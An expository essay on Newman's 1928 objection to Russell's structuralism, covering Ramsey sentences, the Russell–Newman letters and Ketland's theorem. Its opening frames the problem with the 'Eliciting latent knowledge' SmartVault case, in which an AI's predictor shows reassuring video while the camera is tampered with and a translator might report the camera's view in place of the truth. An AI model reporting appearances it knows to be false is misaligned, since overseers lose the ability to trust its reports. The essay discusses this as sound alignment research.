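# Newman's objection and why structure alone does not fix the meaning of human terms

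## What a purely structural translation is

Newman's objection is an argument in the philosophy of science that a description tells people very little if it gives only the pattern of relations among some things and leaves out what the things and the relations are. The mathematician M. H. A. Newman raised it in 1928 against Bertrand Russell's account of physical knowledge. The same difficulty now comes up in artificial intelligence when someone tries to get the answer to an ordinary question from a machine's inner workings. Suppose a person asks a question-answering AI, "Is the diamond in the vault?" The AI has a world model, which is the set of internal states it uses to represent and predict its surroundings. Those states may predict very well, but none of them is labeled in English.

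The setting comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report of the Alignment Research Center. In the report's version, an AI guards a diamond by running a building full of sensors and actuators. A learned predictor in the AI takes in the camera's video and a planned sequence of actions, and outputs the video it predicts the camera will show afterwards. The person sees only the video, and the question is "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" A robber might leave a fake in the diamond's place or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. But if the predictor outputs reassuring video because a robber is going to tamper with the camera, then, as Christiano and colleagues point out, the tampering has to show up somewhere in the states from which it makes the prediction. So the information about the tampering seems to be in those states, and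 the difficulty is finding it.

With luck, diamond could be easy to find in a system's model of the world. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on the reference site Arbital, describes a hypothetical system that writes every carbon atom as the number 6, followed by a list of the atoms bound to it. Anyone who knew this could count the atoms of diamond by looking for each 6 whose list holds exactly four other 6s. The article presents this case as unrealistic. For an arbitrary program that happens to predict what its camera will show, no general rule leads from the program's workings to a statement about diamonds. A person can know exactly what a diamond is and still not know where in the model to look, or in what format.

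A translation map is a rule that assigns states of an AI's world model to the words of a human question. Christiano and colleagues describe one they would like to have. The person thinks of the diamond's location as a single variable, with values such as "Inside the SmartVault", "Inside a robber's pack" and "Out of the country". The predictor might instead have a separate variable for each point (x, y, z) in space, whose value records what is there. The map searches the points until it finds the diamond, then answers with whichever of the person's options covers that point. This procedure is routine, but it assumes that somebody already knows that these variables concern positions and which value stands for a diamond.

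Without them, a person could still rely on pattern. The person's beliefs about the diamond are related to each other: a diamond in the vault is not out of the country, and a diamond in a robber's pack is there because a robber took it. A translation map is *purely structural* when people choose it only because it preserves relations of this kind among the words or beliefs, without also asking what the states are about or what causes them. For example, if two beliefs exclude each other, so do the states that the map assigns to them. The definition concerns the grounds for choosing a map. The correct map presumably preserves most of these relations too, so a purely structural choice could pick it, but the question is whether anything in the method would make that happen.

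### Sameness of structure

*Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (Newman, 1928), which goes on to argue that structure alone fixes little besides the number of things, gives the loose word "structure" an exact sense by defining when two systems have the same structure. Newman illustrates the definition with a map of acquaintances. Each person in a random collection gets exactly one dot on a sheet of paper, and a line joins two dots if the two people know each other and not otherwise. The people and the dots then have the same structure, even though a dot is nothing like a person and a line is nothing like the relation of knowing someone.

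A few definitions fall out of the example:

- The *domain* is the collection of things that a theory or a question is about. Here it is the people, and for the map it is the dots.
- *Cardinality* is the number of things in a domain.
- A *relation in extension* is a relation treated as nothing more than the list of pairs (or triples, and so on) that it holds between. Acquaintance in extension is a list of who knows whom, with no record of how they met or what knowing somebody amounts to.
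- *Structure* is what two systems share when their members can be paired one to one so that related members go to related members, and unrelated to unrelated. Logicians call such a pairing an isomorphism.

Newman adds that a bare collection has no structure. The definition does not apply to dots without lines, or to people with no relation specified among them.

He also gives a smaller example in a footnote. Four people, A, B, C and D, form a society in which A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, while the other two pairs are strangers. Four dots on a circle can represent this society, with neighbouring dots for people who know each other. A can go on any of the four dots, and the rest can follow clockwise or anticlockwise, so there are eight equally correct ways to match people to dots. Someone who has the circle without the names can tell that everyone has two acquaintances, but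 not which dot is A.

Very different systems can share a structure. In *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism*, a survey of the philosophical debate, Frigg and Votsis (2011) give the example of three people ordered by "taller than", three books ordered by "more expensive than" and three suitcases ordered by "heavier than". The trios have only one thing in common, which is that one member bears the relation to both of the others, and one of those two bears it to the last.

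Even within one domain, a list may not settle what a relation is. In a stock example from the philosopher W. V. Quine, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" apply to the same animals but differ in meaning. Anyone who has the list can still rule out "creature with a pharynx", because, as Frigg and Votsis note, planarian flatworms have a pharynx but neither a heart nor a kidney.

### Observation terms, theoretical terms and mixed terms

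A purely structural description treats all words alike. Philosophers of science have usually wanted to treat some of them as better anchored than others.

An *observation term* is a word whose meaning people take as already fixed by what they can observe. Carnap (1966), in *Philosophical Foundations of Physics*, gives the examples "blue", "hard" and "hot". He warns that physicists use "observable" more broadly than philosophers do. When a physicist says that she observed the strength of a current, a philosopher would insist that she saw a pointer at the mark 5.3 and inferred the current. Carnap thought neither was wrong. Observation ranges continuously from looking at a thing to very indirect measurement, and authors draw the line where it suits them.

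A *theoretical term*, such as "electron" or "gene", is a word for something unobserved whose meaning is supposed to come from the theory that uses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013) treats referring to something unobserved and getting meaning from a theory as separate criteria. "Force" is theoretical by the second criterion because every way of measuring a force relies on some law of mechanics, so knowing those laws is part of understanding the word.

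David Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, distinguishes theoretical terms from other terms without appealing to observation. He imagines a detective who tells a long story about X, Y and Z, using the names as though everyone knew them. The listeners know only what they gather from the story. X, Y and Z are the story's theoretical terms. All its other words are what Lewis calls O-terms, which are words the audience already understood. The O does not stand for "observational".

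Lewis's way of drawing the line fits the vault case more easily. The person at the monitor can settle "the picture shows a diamond" by looking, and cannot settle "the diamond is in the vault" that way, but understands both. The scientific case is different because "electron" had to be given a meaning, whereas the person at the monitor already knows what "diamond" means but doesn't know which state in the machine corresponds to it. Both problems have the same form, since somebody has to match words to items that carry no labels, but the person in the vault case knows in advance what a right answer would be about.

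*Mixed terms* are words such as "part of", "near" or "larger than" that apply to both observed and unobserved things. A melon is larger than a grape, and a molecule is larger than an atom. In *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification*, Ketland (2004) sorts relations by the things they hold between, with a separate class for those that link an observable thing to an unobservable one. He admits that this is odd, because it splits quantities like mass and length into three separate relations. The philosopher Pierre Cruse, whose objection Frigg and Votsis report, thinks the sorting is unmotivated. He argues that "larger than" is a single relation, which people can see hold in some cases, so it should count as observable wherever it applies. The dispute affects which words keep their meaning once a theory's other words have lost theirs.

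### Building a Ramsey sentence

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge logician and economist who died at twenty-six, found a way to take the theoretical terms out of a theory. On Carnap's telling, Ramsey was puzzled that "electron" and "spin" do not have meaning in the direct way that "iron rod" does, and he proposed to state theories without such words at all. Here is a theory of two sentences, adapted from an example that Frigg and Votsis take from the philosopher Grover Maxwell:

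> Some radium atom is decaying. Near every decaying radium atom there is a clicking Geiger counter.

"Clicking Geiger counter" is the observation term, "radium atom" and "decaying" are theoretical, and "near" is mixed. We first join the two sentences with "and", then replace the theoretical terms with letters: "Something is both X and Y, and near everything that is both X and Y there is a clicking Geiger counter." X and Y are blanks, so this is not yet true or false. Putting "There are properties X and Y such that" in front of it gives a statement that is true or false and does not mention radium or decay.

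For the version in symbols, let Rx mean that x is a radium atom, Dx that x is decaying, Cy that y is a clicking Geiger counter, and Nyx that y is near x. Read ∃ as "there is", ∀ as "for every", ∧ as "and", → as "if … then". The theory is

∃x (Rx ∧ Dx) ∧ ∀x [(Rx ∧ Dx) → ∃y (Cy ∧ Nyx)]

and its Ramsey sentence is

∃X ∃Y { ∃x (Xx ∧ Yx) ∧ ∀x [(Xx ∧ Yx) → ∃y (Cy ∧ Nyx)] }

The small letters range over things, and the capitals X and Y range over properties. On the usual reading, these are properties in extension, so any collection of things can be X. The mixed term N keeps its meaning here. Someone who distrusts it can also replace it with a third letter, Z, and add a third "there is" in front. Ketland does this, and says he had seen no explicit discussion of whether one should.

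The sentences have to be joined first because translating them one at a time would lose the link between them, which is that they are about the same X and Y. The second sentence would become "There are properties X and Y such that near everything with both there is a clicking counter". This is true even in a laboratory where no counter clicks, since one can pick two properties that nothing has together. The first sentence would not mention counters at all. Ramsey compared the sentences of a theory to those of a story that begins "Once upon a time", which have no complete meaning alone. Carnap shows that to say in Ramsey's language that object number 17 has a mass of five grams, a physicist would have to write out the entire theory and add the remark about object 17 at the end.

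A theory's Ramsey sentence keeps everything that the theory implies in observation terms alone. For example, if the radium theory implies that some Geiger counter is clicking, so does its Ramsey sentence. The Ramsey sentence also keeps the claim that something exists that plays the role physicists give to radium, but it doesn't require them to say exactly what the word "radium" means.

The content of a Ramsey sentence depends on how many of the theory's words it keeps. Ketland gives a theory of time on which the instants, under the relation "before", have the same structure as the real numbers under "less than". If both "instant" and "before" are theoretical, the Ramsey sentence says that there is some set of things, and some relation on it, with the structure of the real numbers. This claim is purely structural in the strict sense because it contains no word for anything in particular. The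 radium sentence is not, because "clicking Geiger counter" and "near" keep their original meanings.

### Intended and unintended interpretations

An *interpretation* assigns things, properties and relations to the words of a theory, and the *intended* interpretation assigns the ones the speakers mean. When people call a sentence true without qualification, they mean that it is true under the intended interpretation, which is also how Ketland defines truth.

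Other interpretations can make the same sentences true. Imagine that a chipped cup stands on a laboratory bench next to a clicking Geiger counter. Let "radium atom" refer only to that cup, and let "decaying" apply to whatever is chipped. Then some "radium atom" is "decaying", and there is a clicking counter near every "radium atom" that is "decaying". Both sentences of the theory hold, and the cup alone is enough to make the Ramsey sentence true, even though nobody who talks about radium means a cup.

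In the vault example, the words are "diamond" and "in the vault", and a translation map interprets them by assigning them states of the world model. The intended map assigns them the states that the system uses to keep track of the diamond. A different map might assign them states that keep track of what the camera will show. The two maps agree as long as the camera shows the vault accurately, so it is hard to train a translator on answers that people have labelled from the video.

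Anyone who proposes a way to fix the meaning of some words therefore has to say what the proposal leaves free, what it holds fixed, and whether the fixed part picks out the intended meaning or just one that fits. In the radium theory, "radium atom" and "decaying" were free, while "clicking Geiger counter", "near" and the logical words were fixed, so a chipped cup could satisfy the theory in place of a decaying radium atom.

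## Russell's claim about the physical world and Newman's reply

In *The Analysis of Matter*, Russell (1927) held that the world consists of events. Some are percepts, such as a patch of colour or a noise, and people know what these are like. Of all other events they know only the structure and what follows from it mathematically. They are roughly in the position of someone who has a map of acquaintances without the names or the key, and who knows the pattern but not who the people are or what relation the lines stand for.

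### Why Russell settled on structure

Russell treated the existence of things other than percepts as a good scientific hypothesis that nobody could prove. Suppose somebody fires a gun on a hilltop every day at noon. The farther away people stand, the longer they wait between seeing the shot and hearing it, and the delay depends on the distance, not on how many listeners stand in between. So it is natural to think that something travels through the places where nobody is listening. He gave more weight to a case in which a man hides behind a curtain while a dictaphone records a conversation in the room. If the man's report and the recording agree, it is hard to believe that nothing happened where the dictaphone stood. On Russell's view, called the causal theory of perception, percepts have causes outside the perceiver, and people infer what they can about those causes.

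Russell took from ordinary scientific practice the principle that different percepts have different stimuli. How much people can infer about the physical world from their percepts depends on this principle. If a person sees two colours side by side, two physically different stimuli have reached the eye. Notes of different pitch form a series, so the stimuli that cause them must also form a series, in some respect that corresponds to pitch. But it does not follow that the stimuli are anything like notes. Similarly, a physicist may draw inferences from the difference between blue and red, but not from what blue looks like.

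Russell thought that physics lost nothing by this, because relations with the same structure share all their logical properties, which he took to include everything that mathematics can express. For example, "before" is transitive: if one event is before another, and that one is before a third, then the first is before the third. Any relation with the same structure as "before" is also transitive. He concluded that from perceptions "it is only structure that we can validly infer". He considered making an exception for time, since people usually assume that the time between their percepts is the same as time in the physical world. He decided against it, arguing that people infer the order of past events from present memories and so know only its mathematical properties.

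Demopoulos and Friedman, in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, suspect that Russell had another reason, which came from physics. In 1914 he had hoped to define physical objects in terms of actual and possible sense-data. By 1927 physics had become so abstract that its description of the world seemed mathematical in a new way, and his earlier program did not capture this.

Newman knew the material well. Grattan-Guinness (2012) reports in *Logic, Topology and Physics* that Newman attended the 1926 Cambridge lectures from which part of the book came, and that he helped Russell with two of its chapters. Newman also found the idea attractive. He compares knowledge of structure to what one could tell a blind man about a picture, and thinks it can be substantial. His example is the claim that matter consists of atoms. The halls, passages and tubes of the London Underground fall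 into clusters, so the best way to describe the whole is to draw a plan of each station and then a map on which every station is a single dot. The Underground "consists of atoms" in this sense, and the property is purely structural. Whether matter also has this property is a real question, which people have to settle by evidence. Demopoulos and Friedman therefore require an account of scientific knowledge to leave such questions open to discovery, and they think that Russell's account does not.

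### The theorem

Newman argues that if people know only the structure, W, of the relation among unperceived events, they can claim only that some relation with structure W holds among those events. But any collection with the right number of members has such a relation, so the claim gives no information beyond the number of events. Russell's doctrine therefore implies that, apart from this number, people can know only what follows from the existence of the unperceived world.

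The step in the middle is a theorem of logic. Newman treats it as obvious once a relation is just a set of pairs. Votsis (2003), in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, prints a proof that he owes to Jeffrey Ketland, and its simplest case goes like this. Take a collection U whose members stand in a relation R with structure W, and let A be any collection with equally many members. Pair the members of U with those of A one to one, and write f(u) for the partner of u. Then define a relation S on A:

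f(u) S f(v) exactly when u R v.

S holds between two members of A exactly when R holds between their partners in U, so S has structure W. The same construction works for relations among three or more things, and for several relations at once. If A has more members than U, some are left over and the rest have structure W.

The proof does not depend on what the members of A are. For example, we can pair the four people in the ring of acquaintances, in order, with a cup, a lamp, a magnet and a stool. The new relation S then holds between cup and lamp, lamp and magnet, magnet and stool, and stool and cup, but not between cup and magnet or lamp and stool. The cup and the lamp need not have anything to do with each other, because S is only a relation in extension.

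Four objects form six pairs. If a relation is symmetric, meaning that it holds in both directions whenever it holds in one, and no object has it to itself, then each pair is simply in or out. That makes 2⁶ = 64 relations. Many of them have the same structure, and there are only 11 structures in all:

| Pairs related | Structure | Relations that have it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing related | 1 |
| 1 | a single pair | 6 |
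| 2 | two pairs that share a member | 12 |
| 2 | two separate pairs | 3 |
| 3 | a triangle, with one object left out | 4 |
| 3 | a star, with one object related to the other three | 4 |
| 3 | a chain | 12 |
| 4 | a ring | 3 |
| 4 | a triangle with the fourth object attached to one corner | 12 |
| 5 | every pair but one | 6 |
| 6 | every pair | 1 |

Each of the 11 structures occurs on any four objects. The ring occurs three times because each object in a ring is unrelated to exactly one other. The cup can be unrelated to the lamp, the magnet or the stool, and each choice determines the rest of the ring.

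"Some relation makes these four a ring" is true of every set of four things, so somebody who learns it learns at most that there are four of them. "Acquaintance makes these four people a ring", however, rules out 61 of the 64 ways in which four people might or might not know each other. Newman therefore holds that a statement about structure is important only if it concerns the structure set up by a given, definite relation.

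Russell's account leaves the relation unspecified. He calls it "causal continuity", and neighbouring points on a map of the world's structure would represent causally continuous events. But if people know only that causal continuity generates W, the name is just a label for whatever relation does so. The same problem affects the question about atoms. Given enough events, some relation sorts them into clusters like the stations of the Underground, and we can know this without doing an experiment.

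Votsis answers that a result can be informative even if we could have derived it without looking. If someone counts two collections of 133 and 123 objects together and gets 256, she learns something about those objects, although arithmetic gives the same sum. Likewise, scientists discover the relations among observable things by experiment, and infer that the unobserved causes have a matching structure. Votsis concedes that it is uninformative to say only that some relation has the structure, but he claims that the structure belongs to the physical system under study. I think this is only a partial answer, because specifying the system does not specify a relation. Counting a collection is informative because it has only one number of members, but four particular people still have all 11 structures under one relation or another.

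Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of the objection. On the first, every non-logical word is removed from a theory, and its content is only that some relations or other fit it. This amounts to a claim about how many objects there are. On the second, people know the structure of the relations that actually hold, so they know a good deal and lack only the identity of the objects. In the example of the four people, this second kind of knowledge narrows 64 possible patterns to three rings. But to have it, people must already mean some particular relation.

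### Real relations and important ones

Russell could reply that a list of pairs should not count as a relation, although his own logic counts any set of pairs as one. Newman considers restricting the term "relation" to "real" relations, as opposed to "fictitious" ones, whose only property is that they hold between the things they hold between. The list that joined the cup to the lamp is fictitious in this sense. Perhaps logic guarantees only fictitious relations, in which case the claim that a real one has structure W would be worth making.

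Newman grants that this might work for things about which nobody knows anything except that they exist. Nobody could name such things, since there would be no way to explain what "this" and "that" referred to. But Russell assumes that people know at least one structure of the world, so they can draw a map of it and name each event after the point that stands for it. A symmetrical map such as the ring allows eight ways to assign the names, but any of them will do, since Newman needs only some suitable relation to exist.

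Once the events have names, real relations between them are easy to find. Newman supposes that there are four events named a, α, β and γ, and he wants a relation that joins a to each of the others and joins no other pair, which is the star in the table. The formula "x is a, and y is α or β or γ" gives a fictitious relation with this structure. For a real one, he offers "denoted by letters of different alphabets". This picks out the right pairs because a is a Latin letter and the rest are Greek, and it does so by a property that the pairs share.

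The example contains a small slip. The relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" is symmetric, so it holds between α and a whenever it holds between a and α, but the formula runs only from a to the Greek letters. The two agree if one ignores direction, as in a drawing of dots and lines. If direction matters, using "x has a Latin name and y has a Greek one" instead repairs the example, so the slip does not undermine the argument.

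Demopoulos and Friedman show that the method is general. Given any list of pairs, one can find a real relation with that structure on some other collection and use it to define a real relation on the original one. For example, someone could draw a dot for each event, join the dots in the required pattern, and call two events related when a line joins their dots. This relation is real by Newman's definition because it depends on the drawn lines and not only on the list. Physicists seem unlikely to have been looking for relations of this kind.

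This forces the defender to distinguish "important" relations from "trivial" ones. Russell had used "important" for a similar purpose at the start of his book. Geometry is true of points in physical space, but also of sets of numbers, if each point is taken to be its list of coordinates, and Russell called the physical interpretation the important one. Newman replies that we have a criterion for choosing between those two collections of objects, since only the physical interpretation involves our percepts. In the defender's case the collection is already settled, and we must choose among relations on it, knowing only which events they relate. Importance would then have to be a basic, unanalysable feature of the world. Newman thinks this absurd, though David Lewis later defended something close to it under the name of natural properties.

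Newman ends this part of the argument with two conditions that any helpful class of relations would have to meet:

- It has to apply to relations between unperceived events.
- Logic alone must not be able to show that some other relation in the class sets up any structure one cares to name.

"Real" fails the second condition, as the alphabets show. "Relations that people can perceive" might meet it but fails the first, because people who know only the structure of unperceived events cannot say that a perceived relation holds among them. Even a class that met both conditions would not be enough without evidence that some structures are not produced by any relation in the class. Newman expects the opposite, based on experience with familiar things. Four people might be related by acquaintance, kinship, shared employers, shared birthdays and much else, and it would not be surprising if these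 relations produced most of the 11 structures.

Newman's own solution requires direct knowledge of one relation. People would have to grasp directly what it means for two unperceived events to be "causally adjoined", that is, near each other in space and time, overlapping, or something similar. They could then know the world's structure with respect to this relation, which he calls causal proximity, and that would be real knowledge. Later theories of causal reference also rely on causation but do not require anyone to grasp it in this way.

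Newman acknowledges the drawbacks. People presumably learn what proximity is from pairs of percepts, and they would have to stretch the idea to apply it inside an atom. The theory had been attractive partly because every term in it undoubtedly had a clear meaning, and that is now open to doubt. And if people can know one non-structural thing about unperceived events, an idealist may ask why they cannot know others.

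### The letters

Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman dated 24 April 1928, which Grattan-Guinness prints along with three that followed. He wrote that Newman had made it "entirely obvious" that Russell's statements about knowing only structure were either false or trivial, and that he was somewhat ashamed of not having noticed this himself. But he added that he had not really meant what he said. He had always assumed that percepts are continuous in space and time with other events. In particular, he thought that a percept and an unperceived event could be co-punctual, and that people can perceive this relation. Five events are co-punctual when some region is common to them all. He had not yet had time to work out how far this assumption would protect him from Newman's objection.

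The book partly supports him. Russell appeals to "spatio-temporal continuity" when he infers the structure of stimuli from percepts. But he also warns people not to take the space of physics to be the space of their perceptions, and he says they can know only the mathematical properties of time. To play the role Newman describes, co-punctuality must be the same relation among unperceived events as among percepts, which is hard to reconcile with what Russell says about space and time.

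In a disputed remark in the letter, Russell wrote in brackets that a claim about the number of things in the world is "not quite so trivial" as it seems if, as is not improbable, the number is finite. Landini (2017), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, thinks that a "not" is missing and that Russell meant "not finite". His argument relies on well-orderings, which arrange things in a line so that every selection from them has a first member. Four things have 24 well-orderings, all with the same structure, so the number of things determines the structure. This is not true of infinitely many things. The orders 0, 1, 2, 3, … and 1, 2, 3, …, 0 contain the same numbers, but only the second has a last member. Russell's construction of points in space-time assumed that events can be well-ordered, and Landini infers that Russell thought he was safe from the objection as long as there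 were infinitely many events.

Landini admits that the signed typescript shows no trace of a missing word, although Russell read it closely enough to correct the spelling of "spacio-" twice. The sentence also makes sense as it stands, since finding that the world contains some particular finite number of events would be a significant discovery. The extra word would not have helped Russell anyway, because infinitely many things can be arranged in either of the two orders above, so it is still trivial that some relation produces each order.

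Russell had asked for Newman's positive view, and Newman replied hesitantly on 29 May. He thought the problem was what people mean by their beliefs about things that nobody perceives, such as the origin of the solar system. He now doubted his own suggestion, because the meaning of "causal proximity" between unperceived events did not seem certain enough to him without further examination. He preferred to start from the idea of things happening one after another in the same place. It seemed to him that he directly understood what it is for unperceived things to happen in succession, whereas he could trace his idea of spatial separation to the qualities of his percepts. He didn't know whether succession was enough "to make a world".

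Russell replied in August by inviting Newman to Cornwall, though the visit seems not to have taken place. In his last letter, sent from Lugano on 2 September, Newman was much more hopeful about structure. He had finished the book, and he wondered whether space-time might be a pattern of simplexes, the counterparts of triangles in higher dimensions, and whether everything might result from how they fit together. Such a pattern can be specified by a list. For example, seven things form a two-dimensional pattern once someone says which trios count as triangles. This looks like the purely structural physics Newman had attacked in April, but he added that some physical property would have to correspond to belonging to the same simplex. His "chief grumble" was that he could not see what distinguished Russell's events from any other portions of space-time. He suggested taking co-punctuality among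 any finite number of events as a basic notion.

Russell seems never to have answered this letter, and he never replied to Newman in print. But in a passage of *Human Knowledge* (1948) that Grattan-Guinness quotes, he wrote that the relation that orders space-time must be definable in terms derived from experience. Otherwise, he said, the claim that space-time has a certain geometry has no substantial empirical content. He proposed contiguity or compresence, as people know them from their own sensations. He did not mention Newman, but this is very close to what Newman had asked for.

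Scholars disagree about whether Russell had changed his mind. Votsis holds that he abandoned pure structuralism. Landini holds that he never did, because he had admitted only a correlation between percepts and their causes, in which each event causes at most one percept but a percept may have many causes. Landini counts this as empirical knowledge that leaves the nature of the causes unknown. The 1948 passage fits Votsis's reading better. Newman's argument also applies to the correlation unless "cause" means something definite, because if there are enough events, *some* relation assigns them to percepts in this way.

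## Scientific theories whose observation words are held fixed

Newman's argument works against a description that has no words left for particular relations. Most scientific theories are not like that. The Ramsey sentence of the radium theory, for example, still contains the words "clicking Geiger counter", so it can be false because the counters do not click, regardless of how many things exist. Several philosophers have hoped that this answers Newman. Whether it does depends on how far the observation words fix the meaning of the others.

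### Three lamps and two hidden objects

In a small example, people can see three lamps, A, B and C. A and B are lit, and C is dark. There are two hidden objects, 1 and 2. According to the theory, a lamp is lit exactly when it is connected to a charged object. "Lamp" and "lit" are observation terms. "Charged" is a theoretical term that applies only to hidden objects, and "connected" is a mixed term because it links a lamp to a hidden object.

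Suppose "charged" and "connected" are both free to mean anything of the right kind. "Charged" can apply to neither hidden object, only to 1, only to 2, or to both, which gives four options. Each of the six pairs of a lamp and a hidden object is either connected or not, so "connected" has 2⁶ = 64 options. Together the two words have 4 × 64 = 256 interpretations.

To find the ones that make the theory true, we can decide what is charged and then consider each lamp in turn. If only object 1 is charged, a lit lamp must be connected to 1 and may or may not be connected to 2, so it has two options. The dark lamp must not be connected to 1 but may or may not be connected to 2, so it also has two.

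| Charged objects | Options for A (lit) | Options for B (lit) | Options for C (dark) | Interpretations that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| only 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| only 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |

In total, 25 interpretations work. The Ramsey sentence requires only one, so it is true. The theory itself is true only if the actual charges and connections are among the 25. If neither hidden object is charged and the lamps run on batteries, the theory is false, but its Ramsey sentence is still true, because object 1 can count as "charged" and the pairs (1, A) and (1, B) can count as "connected".

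The fixed observation words still rule out some theories. Suppose we add to the theory that exactly one object is charged and that it is connected to exactly one lamp. The theory now implies that exactly one lamp is lit. But two are visibly lit, so none of the 256 interpretations makes the theory true. The number of hidden objects also matters. If there were none, no lamp could be connected to one, so the original Ramsey sentence would be false if any lamp were lit. But one hidden object is enough to make it true, whichever lamps are lit.

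### Demopoulos and Friedman's argument

In 1985, Demopoulos and Friedman argued that a similar result holds for every theory. They take Russell to have accepted the Ramsey sentence as the proper statement of scientific knowledge, with words for percepts serving as the observation terms. Any consistent theory is true of some collection of things, perhaps only numbers. If the theory's observational consequences are all true and this collection has as many members as the world has objects, we can pair the members with the objects and copy the theoretical relations across, as in Newman's theorem. Set theory therefore guarantees that some relations among the world's objects fit the theory. If the world has the wrong number of objects, consistency still guarantees that some domain of the right size exists. Demopoulos and Friedman conclude that, on this account, the truth of a physical theory amounts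 to the truth of its observational consequences.

One result is that all theories with the same observational consequences are equally true. The lamp theory even shares its Ramsey sentence with the theory that a lamp is lit exactly when an angry spirit haunts it, because "angry spirit" and "haunts" are replaced by the same two letters as "charged" and "connected". A structuralist may be happy to treat these as one theory in two vocabularies, but it is harder to accept that this theory is true as long as there is a hidden object.

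The result is especially awkward for Russell, who had given up phenomenalism, the view that statements about physical objects reduce to statements about perception. Such a reduction requires at least that the statements about perception imply the physical ones. But if logic alone makes the physical statements true once the number of things is settled, then every statement implies them, including statements about perception. Demopoulos and Friedman point out that Russell's theory thus guarantees the phenomenalist thesis he meant to avoid.

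Their objection relies on the view that people discover the world's structure rather than stipulate it. They acknowledge that someone could reject this view, and that much of the philosophy of science before and after Russell's book did so by treating the theoretical part of science as convention. Russell is unusual because he wanted to keep the idea that structure is discovered while limiting knowledge of the unobserved to structure.

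The argument also depends on what counts as logic. For current physical theories, the proof that suitable relations exist assumes that infinite sets and all their subsets exist. Demopoulos and Friedman, discussing a related program of Carnap's, note that neither assumption belongs to logic in Wittgenstein's *Tractatus* (1921). On that view, it could be an empirical truth that some relation has a given structure. This does not help with the lamps, because all 256 interpretations can be written out.

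Demopoulos and Friedman also read Russell as offering a theory of how theoretical words get their reference. The connection with observation settles the domain, or at least rules out many sets as the domain. The structure is then supposed to settle which relation on that domain each word refers to, but it fails to do so. In the example, observation settles which lamps the theory is about, but the structure leaves 25 candidates for what "charged" and "connected" mean.

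They discuss their own view of reference only briefly. They think that the logical positivists, who held that observation terms partially interpret theoretical terms, did no better than Russell. They doubt that any account will work unless it takes the language of physical theory as the "ultimate parameter" within which reference is fixed. Presumably this means that "charged" refers to charged things, and that nobody could work this out from a more basic vocabulary. This view excludes the unintended interpretations, because a physicist who already speaks the language does not use "charged" to mean an arbitrary list of things. But it doesn't help someone find out what an unfamiliar word refers to.

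### Ketland's theorem

Ketland turned the argument into a theorem in 2004, and found that the original wording needed a correction. He makes these assumptions:

- Observable and unobservable objects form two separate collections, and the theory uses different variables for each.
- Observational relations hold only among observable objects, and theoretical relations only among unobservable ones. Mixed relations hold between the two.
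- The Ramsey sentence replaces both the theoretical and the mixed terms, and keeps the observation terms.
- "There is a relation" covers every relation in extension of the appropriate kind.
- The theory has finitely many axioms, so that it can be written as one sentence.

A *model* of a theory is any collection of things, such as numbers or marks on paper, with relations on it that make the theory true. Ketland calls a model *empirically correct* if its observable part has the same structure as the actual observable things under the actual observational relations. He proves that a theory's Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory has an empirically correct model with as many unobservable things as there really are.

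One direction is easy to prove. If the Ramsey sentence is true, then some relations on the actual objects make the theory true, and those objects with those relations are a model of the required kind.

For the other direction, we can start from a model of the lamp theory on paper. It has three dots, two of them red to stand for lit lamps, and two crosses for the hidden objects. A circle around a cross means "charged", and a line between a dot and a cross means "connected". Because the model is empirically correct, there is a pairing φ of dots with lamps that matches red dots to lit lamps. Because it has the right number of crosses, there is also a pairing ψ of crosses with hidden objects. We now count a hidden object as "charged" if its cross has a circle, and we define

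connected* = {(φ(x), ψ(y)) : a line joins dot x to cross y}.

The lamps and hidden objects then have the same structure as the drawing, so the theory is true of them under this interpretation, and its Ramsey sentence is therefore true. Any pairing ψ gives this result, because only the number of hidden objects matters. The circled cross can be paired with either hidden object, whatever that object is like.

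Ketland aimed the theorem at structural realism, as the philosophers John Worrall and Elie Zahar defend it. They wanted a position between realists, who believe that a successful theory is at least approximately true, and constructive empiricists such as Bas van Fraassen, who believe only that it is empirically adequate. A theory is empirically adequate if it has a model in which all the observable facts fit. Structural realists hoped to add a claim about the theory's structure without claiming to know the nature of unobservable things. If the Ramsey sentence expresses this structure, the theorem shows that the result is what Ketland calls "physics without physics", because they have added only a claim about the number of unobservable things.

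A Ramsey sentence does not reduce to a trivial statement about the size of the domain. Elie Zahar makes this point, and says that people who think otherwise ignore the role of observation. For example, the enlarged lamp theory, on which exactly one lamp is lit, has a false Ramsey sentence even though there are plenty of hidden objects. But this is no defence against the theorem, which explicitly requires empirical correctness. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (Ketland 2013) criticizes Worrall for presenting the objection as though only cardinality were left. As Ketland puts it, the objection is that structural realism of this kind is more or less equivalent to constructive empiricism, which should bother a realist but need not bother a constructive empiricist.

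### When true consequences are not enough

Demopoulos and Friedman had required only that all of a theory's observational consequences be true. This is weaker than having an empirically correct model, and it does not guarantee that the Ramsey sentence is true. Ketland's counterexample in 2004 came from a formal theory of truth. Ketland (2009), in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification, II*, mentions a simpler one by the logician Johan van Benthem. We can picture it as an endless row of visible lamps, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. The theory describes the order of the row correctly and adds three claims about a theoretical property T:

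- Some lamp has T.
- Lamp 0 does not have T.
- If a lamp does not have T, neither does the next one.

Lamp 0 lacks T, so lamp 1 lacks it, so lamp 2 lacks it, and so on for every lamp in the row. No property can satisfy all three claims, so the Ramsey sentence is false.

The theory's observational consequences are nevertheless all true if the observation language can talk about lamps and their order but not about arbitrary sets of lamps. No description in such a language, however long, can rule out extra lamps that come after all the numbered ones and that nobody could reach from lamp 0 in finitely many steps. The theory is true of a suitable longer row if T applies to just the extra lamps, and this longer row agrees with the actual one on every sentence of the observation language. So the theory implies nothing false in that language, even though it does not fit the actual row.

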